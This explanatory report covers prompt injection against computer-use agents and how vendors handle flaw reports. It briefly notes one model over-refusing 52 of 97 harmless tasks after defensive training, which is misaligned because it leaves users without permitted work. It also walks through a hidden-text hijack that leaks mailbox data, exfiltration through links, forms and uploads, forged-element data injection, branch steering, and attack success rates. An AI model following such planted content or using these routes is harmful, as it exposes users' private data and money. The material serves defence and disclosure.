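# Prompt injection against computer-use agents, and how AI vendors handle reports of it

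## How these agents are hijacked and how flaws are reported

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser, desktop or command line on a person's behalf. The user gives it a task, such as comparing hotel prices or answering email, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing, running commands or calling software tools. To do this, it has to read web pages, messages and files, many of them written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the text as if it came from the user. Because agents often work inside the user's own accounts, the user can lose private mail, documents or money. Outside researchers look for these weaknesses and report them to the companies that sell the agents, through channels the software industry built for more ordinary bugs.

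### The agent loop

Every computer-use agent combines a language model, which chooses actions, with a program that carries them out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the two interact. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, 17 in the current version, which include taking a screenshot, clicking at a pair of pixel coordinates, typing a string and zooming in on small text. The model replies with a request, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text without requesting another action, or until the program reaches a preset limit on rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for that company's models.

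The user may type only once, at the start. Everything the model takes in after that can come from the screen, the web or a file. The model can also request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. One batch can finish a multi-step job before anyone has looked at it, so Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to put the check before each action.

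Products built on this loop fall roughly into agentic browsers, desktop agents and coding agents. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that reads pages, follows links and fills in forms. Google's Gemini in Chrome has a similar feature called auto browse. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, the company's separate browser, ChatGPT Atlas, no longer receives updates, so older reports about Atlas concern a retired product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes its successors, a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome. The same app has a desktop agent, Computer Use, which clicks, types and moves files across the user's programs in the background. Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Cowork. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, read a project's files, edit them and run commands.

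These types of agent increasingly overlap. OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026, and Cowork can work in a browser as well as with local files. For security, knowing what an agent can read and do is usually more informative than knowing its category.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The content can be a web page, a product review, an email, a shared document or an image containing text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, except that it tricks the AI instead of a person. The planted text need not look like a command. In one of OpenAI's examples, false information in an email leads the agent to search for the user's bank statements and share them. In another, text in an apartment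 listing gets the agent to recommend the apartment regardless of the user's criteria, which harms the user without stealing anything.

Prompt injection works because of how a model receives its input. A conventional program can keep its instructions separate from its data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent instead keeps the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every page or file that a tool has returned in one running context. Markers separate the pieces, but the model processes them as one sequence, and nothing enforces the rule that a web page has less authority than the user. Vendors train models to respect the difference and add filters, which has reduced the problem but not removed it. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found in content even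 when they conflict with the user's instructions.

People often confuse indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk the model into breaking its vendor's rules, for instance to obtain a recipe for a weapon. The user of an injected agent is instead the victim of an attacker who may never interact with the agent directly. The software developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack that inserts database commands into ordinary form fields. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now take the term to mean any trick typed into a chatbot. Developers who make that mistake tend to dismiss the issue, since they see a chatbot that says something embarrassing as its vendor's problem and not theirs.

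Academic usage also blurs the terms, as when Wang and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for malicious input from the user, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Of the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025, 17 dealt with direct injection and 20 with indirect injection. An attacker can also use a jailbreaker's phrasing in a planted message. The cases differ in whose interests the attack damages. This difference matters when someone reports a flaw, because a vendor may want to hear about users whose agents were hijacked through a different channel from reports of rule-breaking output.

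### One hijack, step by step

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a long page of hotel reviews. An attacker has posted one of the reviews, with a passage hidden in white text on a white background.

1. The agent fetches the text of the page. The hidden passage arrives with everything else, although the user, looking at the same page, sees a blank space. (An agent that worked purely from screenshots would miss white-on-white text, so an attacker would have to put the words into an image or print them too faintly for a person to notice.)
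2. The passage presents itself as part of the job. It implies that a complete summary needs a detail from the user's recent booking email.
3. The model accepts this as a step in its task and asks to open the user's webmail in a new tab. The user has already signed in, so the mailbox opens without a password.
4. The agent reads the messages. Their contents now sit in the same context as the attacker's passage.
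5. Still following the passage, the agent loads a web address on a server that the attacker controls, with the private detail attached to the end of the address. The server records the request, and the data has left.
6. The agent goes back to the reviews and writes a reasonable summary, which may be all that the user notices.

None of these actions looks strange by itself, because agents often open mailboxes and load unfamiliar addresses at their users' request. The sequence is an attack because nobody with authority asked for steps 3 to 5. A defence can try to stop the attack at several points. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan incoming content for signs of an injection, which would act at step 1, and a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's original request, which might stop step 3 or step 5. The comparison is easier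 when the request is narrow. If the user had asked the agent to read the mail and do whatever was needed, opening the mailbox would match the request, which is why OpenAI advises against such broad instructions.

### Why logged-in sessions matter

Step 3 worked because websites treat an agent's clicks as the user's own. After someone signs in, the site gives the browser a small token called a session cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. The site attributes any request with that cookie to the user, and an agent's clicks in the same browser send the same cookie. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports that Raul Klugman-Onitza and João Donato, researchers at the security company Zenity, observed that the agent in effect inherits the user's identity, along with access to services such as Google Drive and Slack.

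Browsers have long stopped code on one website from reading the user's data on another, so a hostile review page cannot open the user's mailbox. But an agent moves information between sites as part of its job, so a page that hijacks the agent can use it to reach data that the page's own code could not read.

Vendors disclose these risks. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that the feature can access sites they have signed into, and gives as an example of injection an instruction to take private information from emails or documents and post it on a public website. Google's password manager can sign the agent in without revealing the password to it, but a hijacked agent does not need the password once the session is open. Gemini Spark, a Google agent, can use either the user's own Chrome or a remote browser. The remote browser provides stronger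 separation, because a task there stops when a site asks for a sign-in and waits for the user to take over. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a cruder form of separation, a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts.

Exposure can be wider on the desktop. Cowork runs its code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this isolation does not limit what Claude reads or does through the access a user has granted. It also warns that no sandbox separates Claude from whatever is open on the screen when Claude operates it directly. Claude asks permission before using each application, but a link clicked in a permitted application will open even if it leads to an application the user never approved.

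### The three conditions for theft

Willison attributes the danger to a combination of three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the content it reads can make it fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one capability prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out.

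A browser agent in a logged-in profile meets all three conditions as soon as the user turns it on. An assistant with access only to an email account also meets them, because the inbox contains secrets, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send email. Coding agents are easier to restrict. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud tasks have no internet access by default after setup, and OpenAI's reasons include prompt injection and the loss of code or secrets. Users can turn internet access on, and many programming tasks need it.

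Anthropic lists two conditions for a successful attack instead of Willison's three: the agent can read information from outside the user's trusted boundary, and it can take actions that could compromise the user. The two accounts seem compatible. Anthropic's covers any kind of harm, including its own example of an email that gets the agent to transfer $1,000, which doesn't require leaking a secret. Willison's is narrower and gives more practical guidance on preventing data theft, because it identifies a third condition that could be removed. Both leave the user with an awkward trade-off, since the capabilities that make an attack possible are also the reasons for having an agent.

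### How the data gets out

Vendors have mostly tried to remove the last of the three conditions, a way to send data out. Willison has collected dozens of exfiltration cases in commercial products, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took. But an agent that can use the web has many such routes.

Links and images are the simplest way for a hijacked agent to leak data. The site that receives a request normally logs the whole web address, including any text added to the end. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the request may happen in the background, when the agent loads an embedded image or previews a link, so data can leak even if the chat shows nothing sensitive. If the agent only prints a link, the user usually has to click it to send the request. But PromptArmor's *Threat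 Intelligence*, from a company that sells AI security services, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch link previews automatically, which makes the same sort of request without a click.

Allowing only well-known sites offers limited protection because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI chose a stricter test, under which ChatGPT's agent may fetch an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to user conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to find another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to proceed. The test covers only leaks through the address itself. In principle, an attacker could also get around it by publishing many addresses in advance and having the agent reveal data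 through its choice of which ones to fetch.

An attacker can also steal a user's private details by getting the agent to type them into a form on a hostile page and submit it. This is hard to tell apart from normal use, because people want agents to fill in forms with their details, and Google states that Gemini may share personal information with a site while completing a task there. As a safeguard, Google asks the user before the agent submits a form, but this depends on the user reading what is in it.

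Messages can carry far more data. An agent with access to email can forward whole conversations, and one with access to a calendar, chat or public forum can put secrets in an invitation, message or post. The common safeguard is again to ask for confirmation.

A hijacked agent can send entire documents to an attacker by uploading them to a trusted service. PromptArmor describes injections that give the agent the attacker's credentials for such a service, so that it uploads the user's files to the attacker's account. In PromptArmor's example, the service was Anthropic's own API, which Claude Cowork could reach.

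That undermines a standard corporate defence, the list of approved domains. The list controls which sites an agent may contact, but not whose account on a site receives the data. For instance, programmers commonly approve npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, so that coding agents can install software. Anyone with a free account can also publish there, so PromptArmor warns that a hijacked agent could put the data into a package that the attacker then downloads. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, but its argument depends only on these services accepting uploads from the public. A list may also cover less than its owner assumes. Anthropic says that Cowork's permissions for outgoing network traffic do not apply to the web search and web fetch tools or to Claude in Chrome.

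### The life of a vulnerability report

A researcher who finds a working chain of this kind usually reports it privately. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first, and the two agree on when to publish. Many vendors run a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel with rules for reports. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that also pays researchers. Companies often run these programmes through an intermediary such as HackerOne, which hosts the submissions and sometimes does the first screening.

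A report to the vendor identifies the product and version, gives the steps that reproduce the flaw, and explains what an attacker would gain. For a prompt injection, the steps have to include the planted content, the user's request, and the agent's permissions. A count of successes and failures also helps, because models do not behave identically every time and a vendor who tries an attack only once may wrongly conclude that it does not work.

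The vendor acknowledges the report, then decides whether the flaw is real, whether the programme covers it, whether the company already knew about it, and how serious it is. The researcher may disagree with these judgements. Techlicious reports that Anthropic closed two submissions about its Chrome extension within a day, saying that it already knew about one flaw and that the other could not be reached from outside its own systems, a claim that independent researchers dispute.

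Many programmes rate the seriousness of flaws with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether an attack works over the network, how complex it is, whether it needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. These criteria are hard to apply to a hijacked agent. Suppose the stolen booking email counts as a serious loss of confidentiality with no other damage. Under CVSS version 3.1, the flaw scores 7.5, or "high", if the scorer considers the attack simple and decides that the victim did nothing to enable it. If the user's request for a summary counts as a necessary action, the score falls to 6.5, or "medium". If the scorer also considers the attack complex, perhaps because it succeeds only some of the time, the score is 5.3. All three scores are defensible,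 so a programme that ties payments to severity could pay different amounts for the same flaw.

After triage, engineers prepare a fix, or a mitigation that makes the attack harder without removing its cause. If the flaw is in a service on the vendor's servers, the change reaches every user at once, without an update to install. A careful vendor then asks the researcher to retest, since a patch may block the submitted attack but not a reworded version. The process can be quick. The security company Koi reported a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension on 26 December 2025 and saw a fix 20 days later, on 15 January 2026, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*.

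Next, the vendor publishes an advisory, the researcher publishes an article, or both do. The flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is a 2025 injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The number lets security teams, scanners and news reports refer to the flaw unambiguously, but it does not show how severe the flaw is or whether anyone has exploited it. Hundreds of organisations are authorised to issue the numbers, and large software companies generally issue them for their own products, so the company whose product has the flaw may decide whether the flaw gets a public CVE record.

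A bounty programme's rules determine what counts as a finding and whether payment comes after triage or only after the fix. OpenAI offers rewards for prompt injections when the researcher shows a realistic attack path that could expose user data. Showing only that the model followed a planted instruction would presumably not qualify.

### Deadlines and safe harbour

Vendors may never give researchers permission to publish, so researchers customarily set a deadline of 90 days from the private report, then publish whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the norm after 2014. The team later began waiting up to 30 more days to release technical details when the vendor fixes the flaw in time, so that users can install the update. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The 90-day deadline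 is a convention, not a law, and other organizations use different periods. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for vulnerability reports, uses 45 days.

Researchers defend deadlines because some vendors would otherwise delay acting on reports while users remained unknowingly exposed. Vendors object that publishing a flaw before it is fixed shows criminals how to exploit it. The usual 90-day deadline doesn't fit computer-use agents well, and it isn't obvious whether it should be shorter or longer. A vendor can block a particular route for sending data out on its own servers within days, which suggests that 90 days is generous. But making the model itself more resistant may take a new round of training, and anyone who reads a full write-up can copy the injection, since it is only text.

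Researchers also take a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act both criminalise unauthorised access to computers, and a security test can look much like an attack. Safe harbour is a vendor's written promise to treat research within its rules as authorised and not to sue or seek prosecution over it. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has directed federal prosecutors to decline charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

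A vendor can give permission only for its own systems, but a test of a hijacked agent may involve one company's model, another's browser and a third's mail service. A prudent researcher therefore plants the text on their own page and steals data only from test accounts they created. OpenAI says the monitors it uses to block attacks also help it catch people who research and test injections on its platform. These monitors may mistake a researcher for an attacker, so a researcher would want the safe harbour to cover the loss of an account as well as a lawsuit.

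## Why fixing prompt injection differs from fixing an ordinary bug

To fix an ordinary bug, an engineer corrects the faulty code and can then show that the reported input no longer does any harm. A researcher who retests that input gets the same result every time. Prompt injection can rarely be fixed this way, because it comes from how language models take in text rather than from a single line of code. Vendors can still do a good deal about it, but their options differ greatly in what they change.

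### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types into a name field into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command can end the name early, and the database will run the rest. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

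*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against treating the two problems as alike. He argues that a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a SQL query. Suppose a recruiter tells a model to score a CV and then supplies the CV. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so if the CV contains a hidden order to approve the candidate, nothing in the model marks that order as data. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf.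 Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging, and should not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this intuition into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same numbers in a user's request as in a hostile review. Given some internal representation, the best possible guess about whether it came from a trusted source has an error rate of

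½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the trusted and untrusted representations differ. It runs from 0, when they are identically distributed, to 1, when they never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error.

The theorem is weaker than it first looks. Overlap is obvious for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it, rather than derive it, for the model's later internal states, which reflect position and context. The theorem also shows only that the error rate is above zero, which could mean one in ten or one in a billion. This is a reason to distrust promises of perfect prevention inside the model, but it doesn't show that training cannot make attacks rare. The theorem also exempts designs in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow, which is probably the most useful part for a vendor.

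Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in a way that a better model would not change. A website never needs to treat a visitor's name as a command, but people often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example by following the setup instructions in a file. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would prevent such tasks, which Wang and colleagues call context-dependent. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed could not support these tasks.

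The history of SQL injection may be a better guide to prompt injection than its fix is. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks if companies build AI into most of their software without designing for prompt injection.

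### Possible fixes, from the narrowest to the broadest

The easiest response to a report is to block the submitted text, or phrases like it. This stops people who copy the attack and does little harm beyond false alarms on pages that merely quote it. But it doesn't stop attackers who reword the text, which they can do in endless ways.

A vendor can add a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, telling the model to ignore commands in web pages. It can also mark off the untrusted text with special characters, a technique called spotlighting, or repeat the user's request after that text. These changes take minutes to make, barely slow the agent, and stop some crude attacks. But the model receives the warning in the same stream of text as the attacker's commands, and may follow either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an adaptive attack, one revised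 in response to the defence, beat both spotlighting and the repeated request more than 95% of the time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tested a very small model, found that a warning changed the chance of at least one successful attack in ten attempts by only 0.3 percentage points.

Training the model to disregard instructions in the content it reads benefits every product that uses the model. Such training has clearly helped. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions from a standard benchmark. Those attacks were fixed in advance, however, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found such training brittle when the training examples did not cover the attacker's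 strategy. Training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, saw Claude Fable 5 refuse 52 of 97 harmless tasks. They suspect that the model had learned to associate that test environment with attacks, so the refusal rate may not reflect everyday use.

Detectors, such as those in Claude in Chrome, are separate programs, often other language models, so an attacker has to fool both the detector and the agent. This makes attacks harder. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams that eventually got past a simple text classifier had first failed 89 times on average, and those that got past a language model acting as judge had first failed 506 times. Detectors also take time, cost money and raise false alarms. One that Wang and colleagues tested tripled the agent's running time, although they used an old model, GPT-4o-mini.

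Asking the user to confirm an action puts the decision outside the model. This works when the user can see that something is wrong, such as a payment to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Even an alert user may lack the information needed to decide. Choi and colleagues found that Claude in Chrome asked permission to click without identifying the element or giving a reason, so users could not tell a hijacked click from a normal one. In the coding agents they attacked, the explanation shown with the request repeated the attacker's false story. More detailed and more frequent questions would help, but at some point answering them would take as much effort as doing the task.

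Removing a tool or a route for sending data out gives firmer protection, because even a fully hijacked agent cannot use a capability it lacks. David C favours such limits and endorses the rule that a model processing someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. At the extreme, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. Planted content cannot hijack this agent, but the agent could hardly compare hotels, because it would not see what its searches returned.

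Milder restrictions in ordinary code can also work well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before delivery and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A browser agent is probably harder to protect this way. The testers had planted the secrets, so the filter could look for them, but nobody has a list of everything sensitive in a mailbox.

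Another such restriction is a list of approved destinations. It blocks leaks to other sites, as *The Framing Gap* (2026) notes, but also blocks legitimate traffic to them. Attackers can still do damage with the capabilities that remain. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security. Fogel described attacks that lists of approved commands had made easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them. Fogel also discussed Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of Willison's three capabilities in a session without human approval, and said that attacks had succeeded with only two. This need not contradict Willison, since an attacker who wants files deleted, for instance, doesn't need the agent to be able to send data out.

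### Separating the planner from untrusted content

The most ambitious fix changes the agent's architecture so that the model choosing the actions never reads text written by strangers. Willison proposed a version with two models in 2023. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed it into CaMeL, a system with enforceable rules. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

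1. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has the text formatted, and emails the result to John Doe's address.
2. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the calendar's contents in a variable that the planner never sees.
3. To format the text, the interpreter passes it to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
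4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, labels that *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as sources and readers. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call. It could, for instance, refuse to email a confidential document to an unauthorised address.

The planner works much like a parameterised query. It sets the commands first, and untrusted text can only fill in the blanks. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity, which means the agent takes only the actions in the plan, in the order and under the conditions the plan sets. In the earlier hotel-review example, a plan to summarise a page would contain no step that opens the user's mailbox, and the hidden passage could not add one even if it completely controlled the quarantined model's output.

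The guarantee does not cover the contents of the variables, so a hostile calendar entry could still rewrite the email to John Doe. CaMeL's policies can restrict where such data goes, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that writing them takes expertise and that no automatic method exists.

The design also makes agents much less useful. The planner must anticipate the format of results it never sees, and it cannot handle tasks whose steps are written in the untrusted content. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planners cope better with the restriction.

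They also found that the guarantee fails when agents pass work to one another. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, another coordinated the task, and the third sent the messages. The coordinator pasted a summary of the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database then reached the messaging agent's planner, which added a step emailing the applicants' data to an outside address. They stopped this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read, with a further loss of about three points.

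### What a screen-reading agent still exposes

CaMeL suits agents whose tools have clear meanings. A policy can inspect the recipient and body of a command to send an email, but a click at a pair of coordinates might log in, delete a file or buy something, depending on what is there. A screen-reading agent also normally looks at the screen before choosing each step, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do.

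Foerster and colleagues get around this by having the planner write a complete branching plan in advance. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined check compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the result to choose among the branches already written. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo, a simulated environment whose tools have clear meanings.

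The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. That figure is generous because it counts a task as passed if any one of five plans works. A real user could not let an agent send five versions of an email and keep the best. On the same 109 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, a single plan succeeded 28% of the time. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Swapping the screen-reading model made little difference, so most of any improvement would have to come from better planners.

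Foerster and colleagues call the remaining weakness branch steering. The attacker causes the vision model to give a false report, which sends the agent down a branch already in the plan. For example, most browsing plans include a routine for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker draws a fake notice inside an advertisement, the vision model finds it, and the interpreter clicks on it, which takes the agent to the attacker's site. Every action is in the plan, so control-flow integrity holds.

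The researchers tried to detect fake notices by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which worked for simple banners but not for more elaborate ones. A second vision model struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without raising false alarms, and the researchers also fooled it by altering pixels in an advertisement. The attacker has to predict the plan, which is easy for a cookie notice and much harder for a bank transfer. Planner separation is still a large improvement, because an attacker can misdirect planned steps but cannot add new ones. It offers less protection when the plan includes a payment, because that gives the attacker something valuable to misdirect.

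### False data in place of false instructions

A fake cookie notice contains no order for the agent to obey. Choi and colleagues studied the broader class of attacks that rely on false information, which they call agent data injection. They count it as a kind of indirect prompt injection, although it needs no planted instruction. An agent receives data it has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email, mixed with data anyone could have written, such as the email's body. The attacker writes text that imitates the format of the trusted data, and the model mistakes it for a genuine record.

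In one attack, a user asks a browser agent to summarise product reviews. The agent's page-reading tool turns the page into a numbered list of elements. One review contains text that looks like a list entry for a "Read More" button, but with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The model, still working on the user's task, asks for a click on that number to read the rest of the review, and buys the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers that an attacker could not predict. A similar forgery made an outsider's comment on a software project appear to come from the project's maintainer, and led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run the outsider's command. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

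SQL injection also relies on forged punctuation, but one of the old remedies for it fails against prompt injection. Software can put a backslash before a quotation mark in a visitor's input to neutralise it, because a database follows exact rules about which marks count as delimiters. Language models often treated the neutralised marks as real delimiters, and sometimes did the same with dollar signs used in place of quotation marks. Removing every suspicious character worked much better, but damaged the web addresses and file paths that agents need to read.

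False data can do harm even where false instructions are blocked. In a version of AgentDojo with 108 added data attacks, run on GPT-5.2, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence, while false data succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence. A detector built to spot injected instructions caught none of the 108 data attacks. CaMeL's separation of planner and reader cut their success rate to 25.0%, and adding its ordinary policies lowered it only to 23.1%. The researchers blamed this on a bug that lost some of the tags. The strictest version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent could complete fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random field names, 28.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks.

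The researchers knew the agent's data format when they designed these attacks, so the rates do not measure the risk on an ordinary web page. The pattern still seems robust. Wang and colleagues found that defences that reliably blocked unauthorised tools did little when planted text changed an account number or a fact the agent used to make a decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise concludes that separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough, because hostile values can still reach the agent's tool calls.

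### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Many of these fixes make an attack less likely to succeed without making it impossible. The protection this gives depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

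If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and 95% in 300. If a defence cuts the success rate per attempt tenfold, to 0.1%, 1,000 attempts bring the chance back to 63%. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a vendor would need to cut the rate to about one in 100,000. Attempts can also take very little effort. If 100 people's agents read the same planted review, the attacker gets 100 attempts by writing one review, although success then means hijacking at least one of those agents, not a particular one.

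The formula assumes that attempts are independent and share the same p, which is often false. Suppose one attack text in a hundred always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but someone who picks a text at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found a milder form of this effect. Varied attacks behaved almost independently and had a 99.6% chance of success within ten attempts, compared with 93.6% for resending a single prompt.

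The contest results in *LLMail-Inject* also fit the simple formula badly. With a single shared p, the number of failures before the first success should have a standard deviation about equal to its mean. For the text classifier, the mean was 89 and the standard deviation was 426, so the chance of success must have varied widely between teams or levels. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the same effect in jailbreak data. As attempts increase, the success rate averaged over many prompts approaches 100% much more slowly than the formula predicts, because the harder prompts keep failing after the easy ones have succeeded.

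An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula suggests, because p rises with each attempt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. Repetition alone would explain some of that difference. But David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a vendor that logs failed tool calls may notice the attackers before they succeed.

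### What "patched" can mean

A vendor who calls a prompt injection flaw patched could mean any of the following.

1. Text blocked: the submitted attack no longer works. A reworded version might.
2. Rate lowered: attacks of this kind succeed less often, usually because of training or a detector. The claim means little without the new rate, the number of attempts, and whether the attackers could adapt.
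3. Route closed: ordinary code now prevents a particular action or leak, whatever the model tries to do. This is the closest to a conventional patch, and a researcher can check it in the same way. An attacker may still be able to hijack the agent and use another route.
4. Control separated: untrusted content can no longer add actions to the agent's plan. False data can still corrupt the planned actions or steer the agent between them.

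A patch for SQL injection normally removes the cause. No fix described here does that for a general-purpose agent that reads strangers' text and acts on it. When a vendor announces a fix without details, it may have blocked only the wording of the reported attack, or it may have closed the route the attack used. The original attack fails in both cases, so repeating it won't show which fix was made. The researcher also has to try rewordings, other routes, and false data that contains no instructions.

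## Controlled tests of how often attacks succeed

Researchers calculate attack success rates differently. Some count an attack as successful once the agent starts to follow the injected instructions, some only when the harm is complete, and some only when the agent also hides the harm from the user. Some divide by the number of attempts, others by the number of scenarios, regardless of how many attempts each scenario allowed. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 alone range from 0.5% to 83%. A rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do and what the researchers counted.

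### Planted comments and pop-ups

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment that joins a virtual Linux desktop to private copies of a forum, a workplace chat site and a file-sharing site. An agent can read a hostile comment on one of these sites and then damage files on the desktop, without putting any real system at risk. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a comment, a message or a shared file, and cannot see the user's request. The tests assume, however, that the attacker has correctly guessed what the request is about. For example, a request to install a program leads to a page where the attacker's text about installing that program claims that an extra, harmful step is necessary. Combining nine ordinary tasks with 24 attacker's goals, with two wordings of every task and every goal, gives 864 tests.

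In the main experiment, the agent started on the page with the planted text, so it could not avoid the attack by failing to find the page. The researchers ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. They checked this with scripts that inspected the computer afterwards. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of tests against GPT-4o, 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools, and 7.6% against Operator, an early OpenAI agent.

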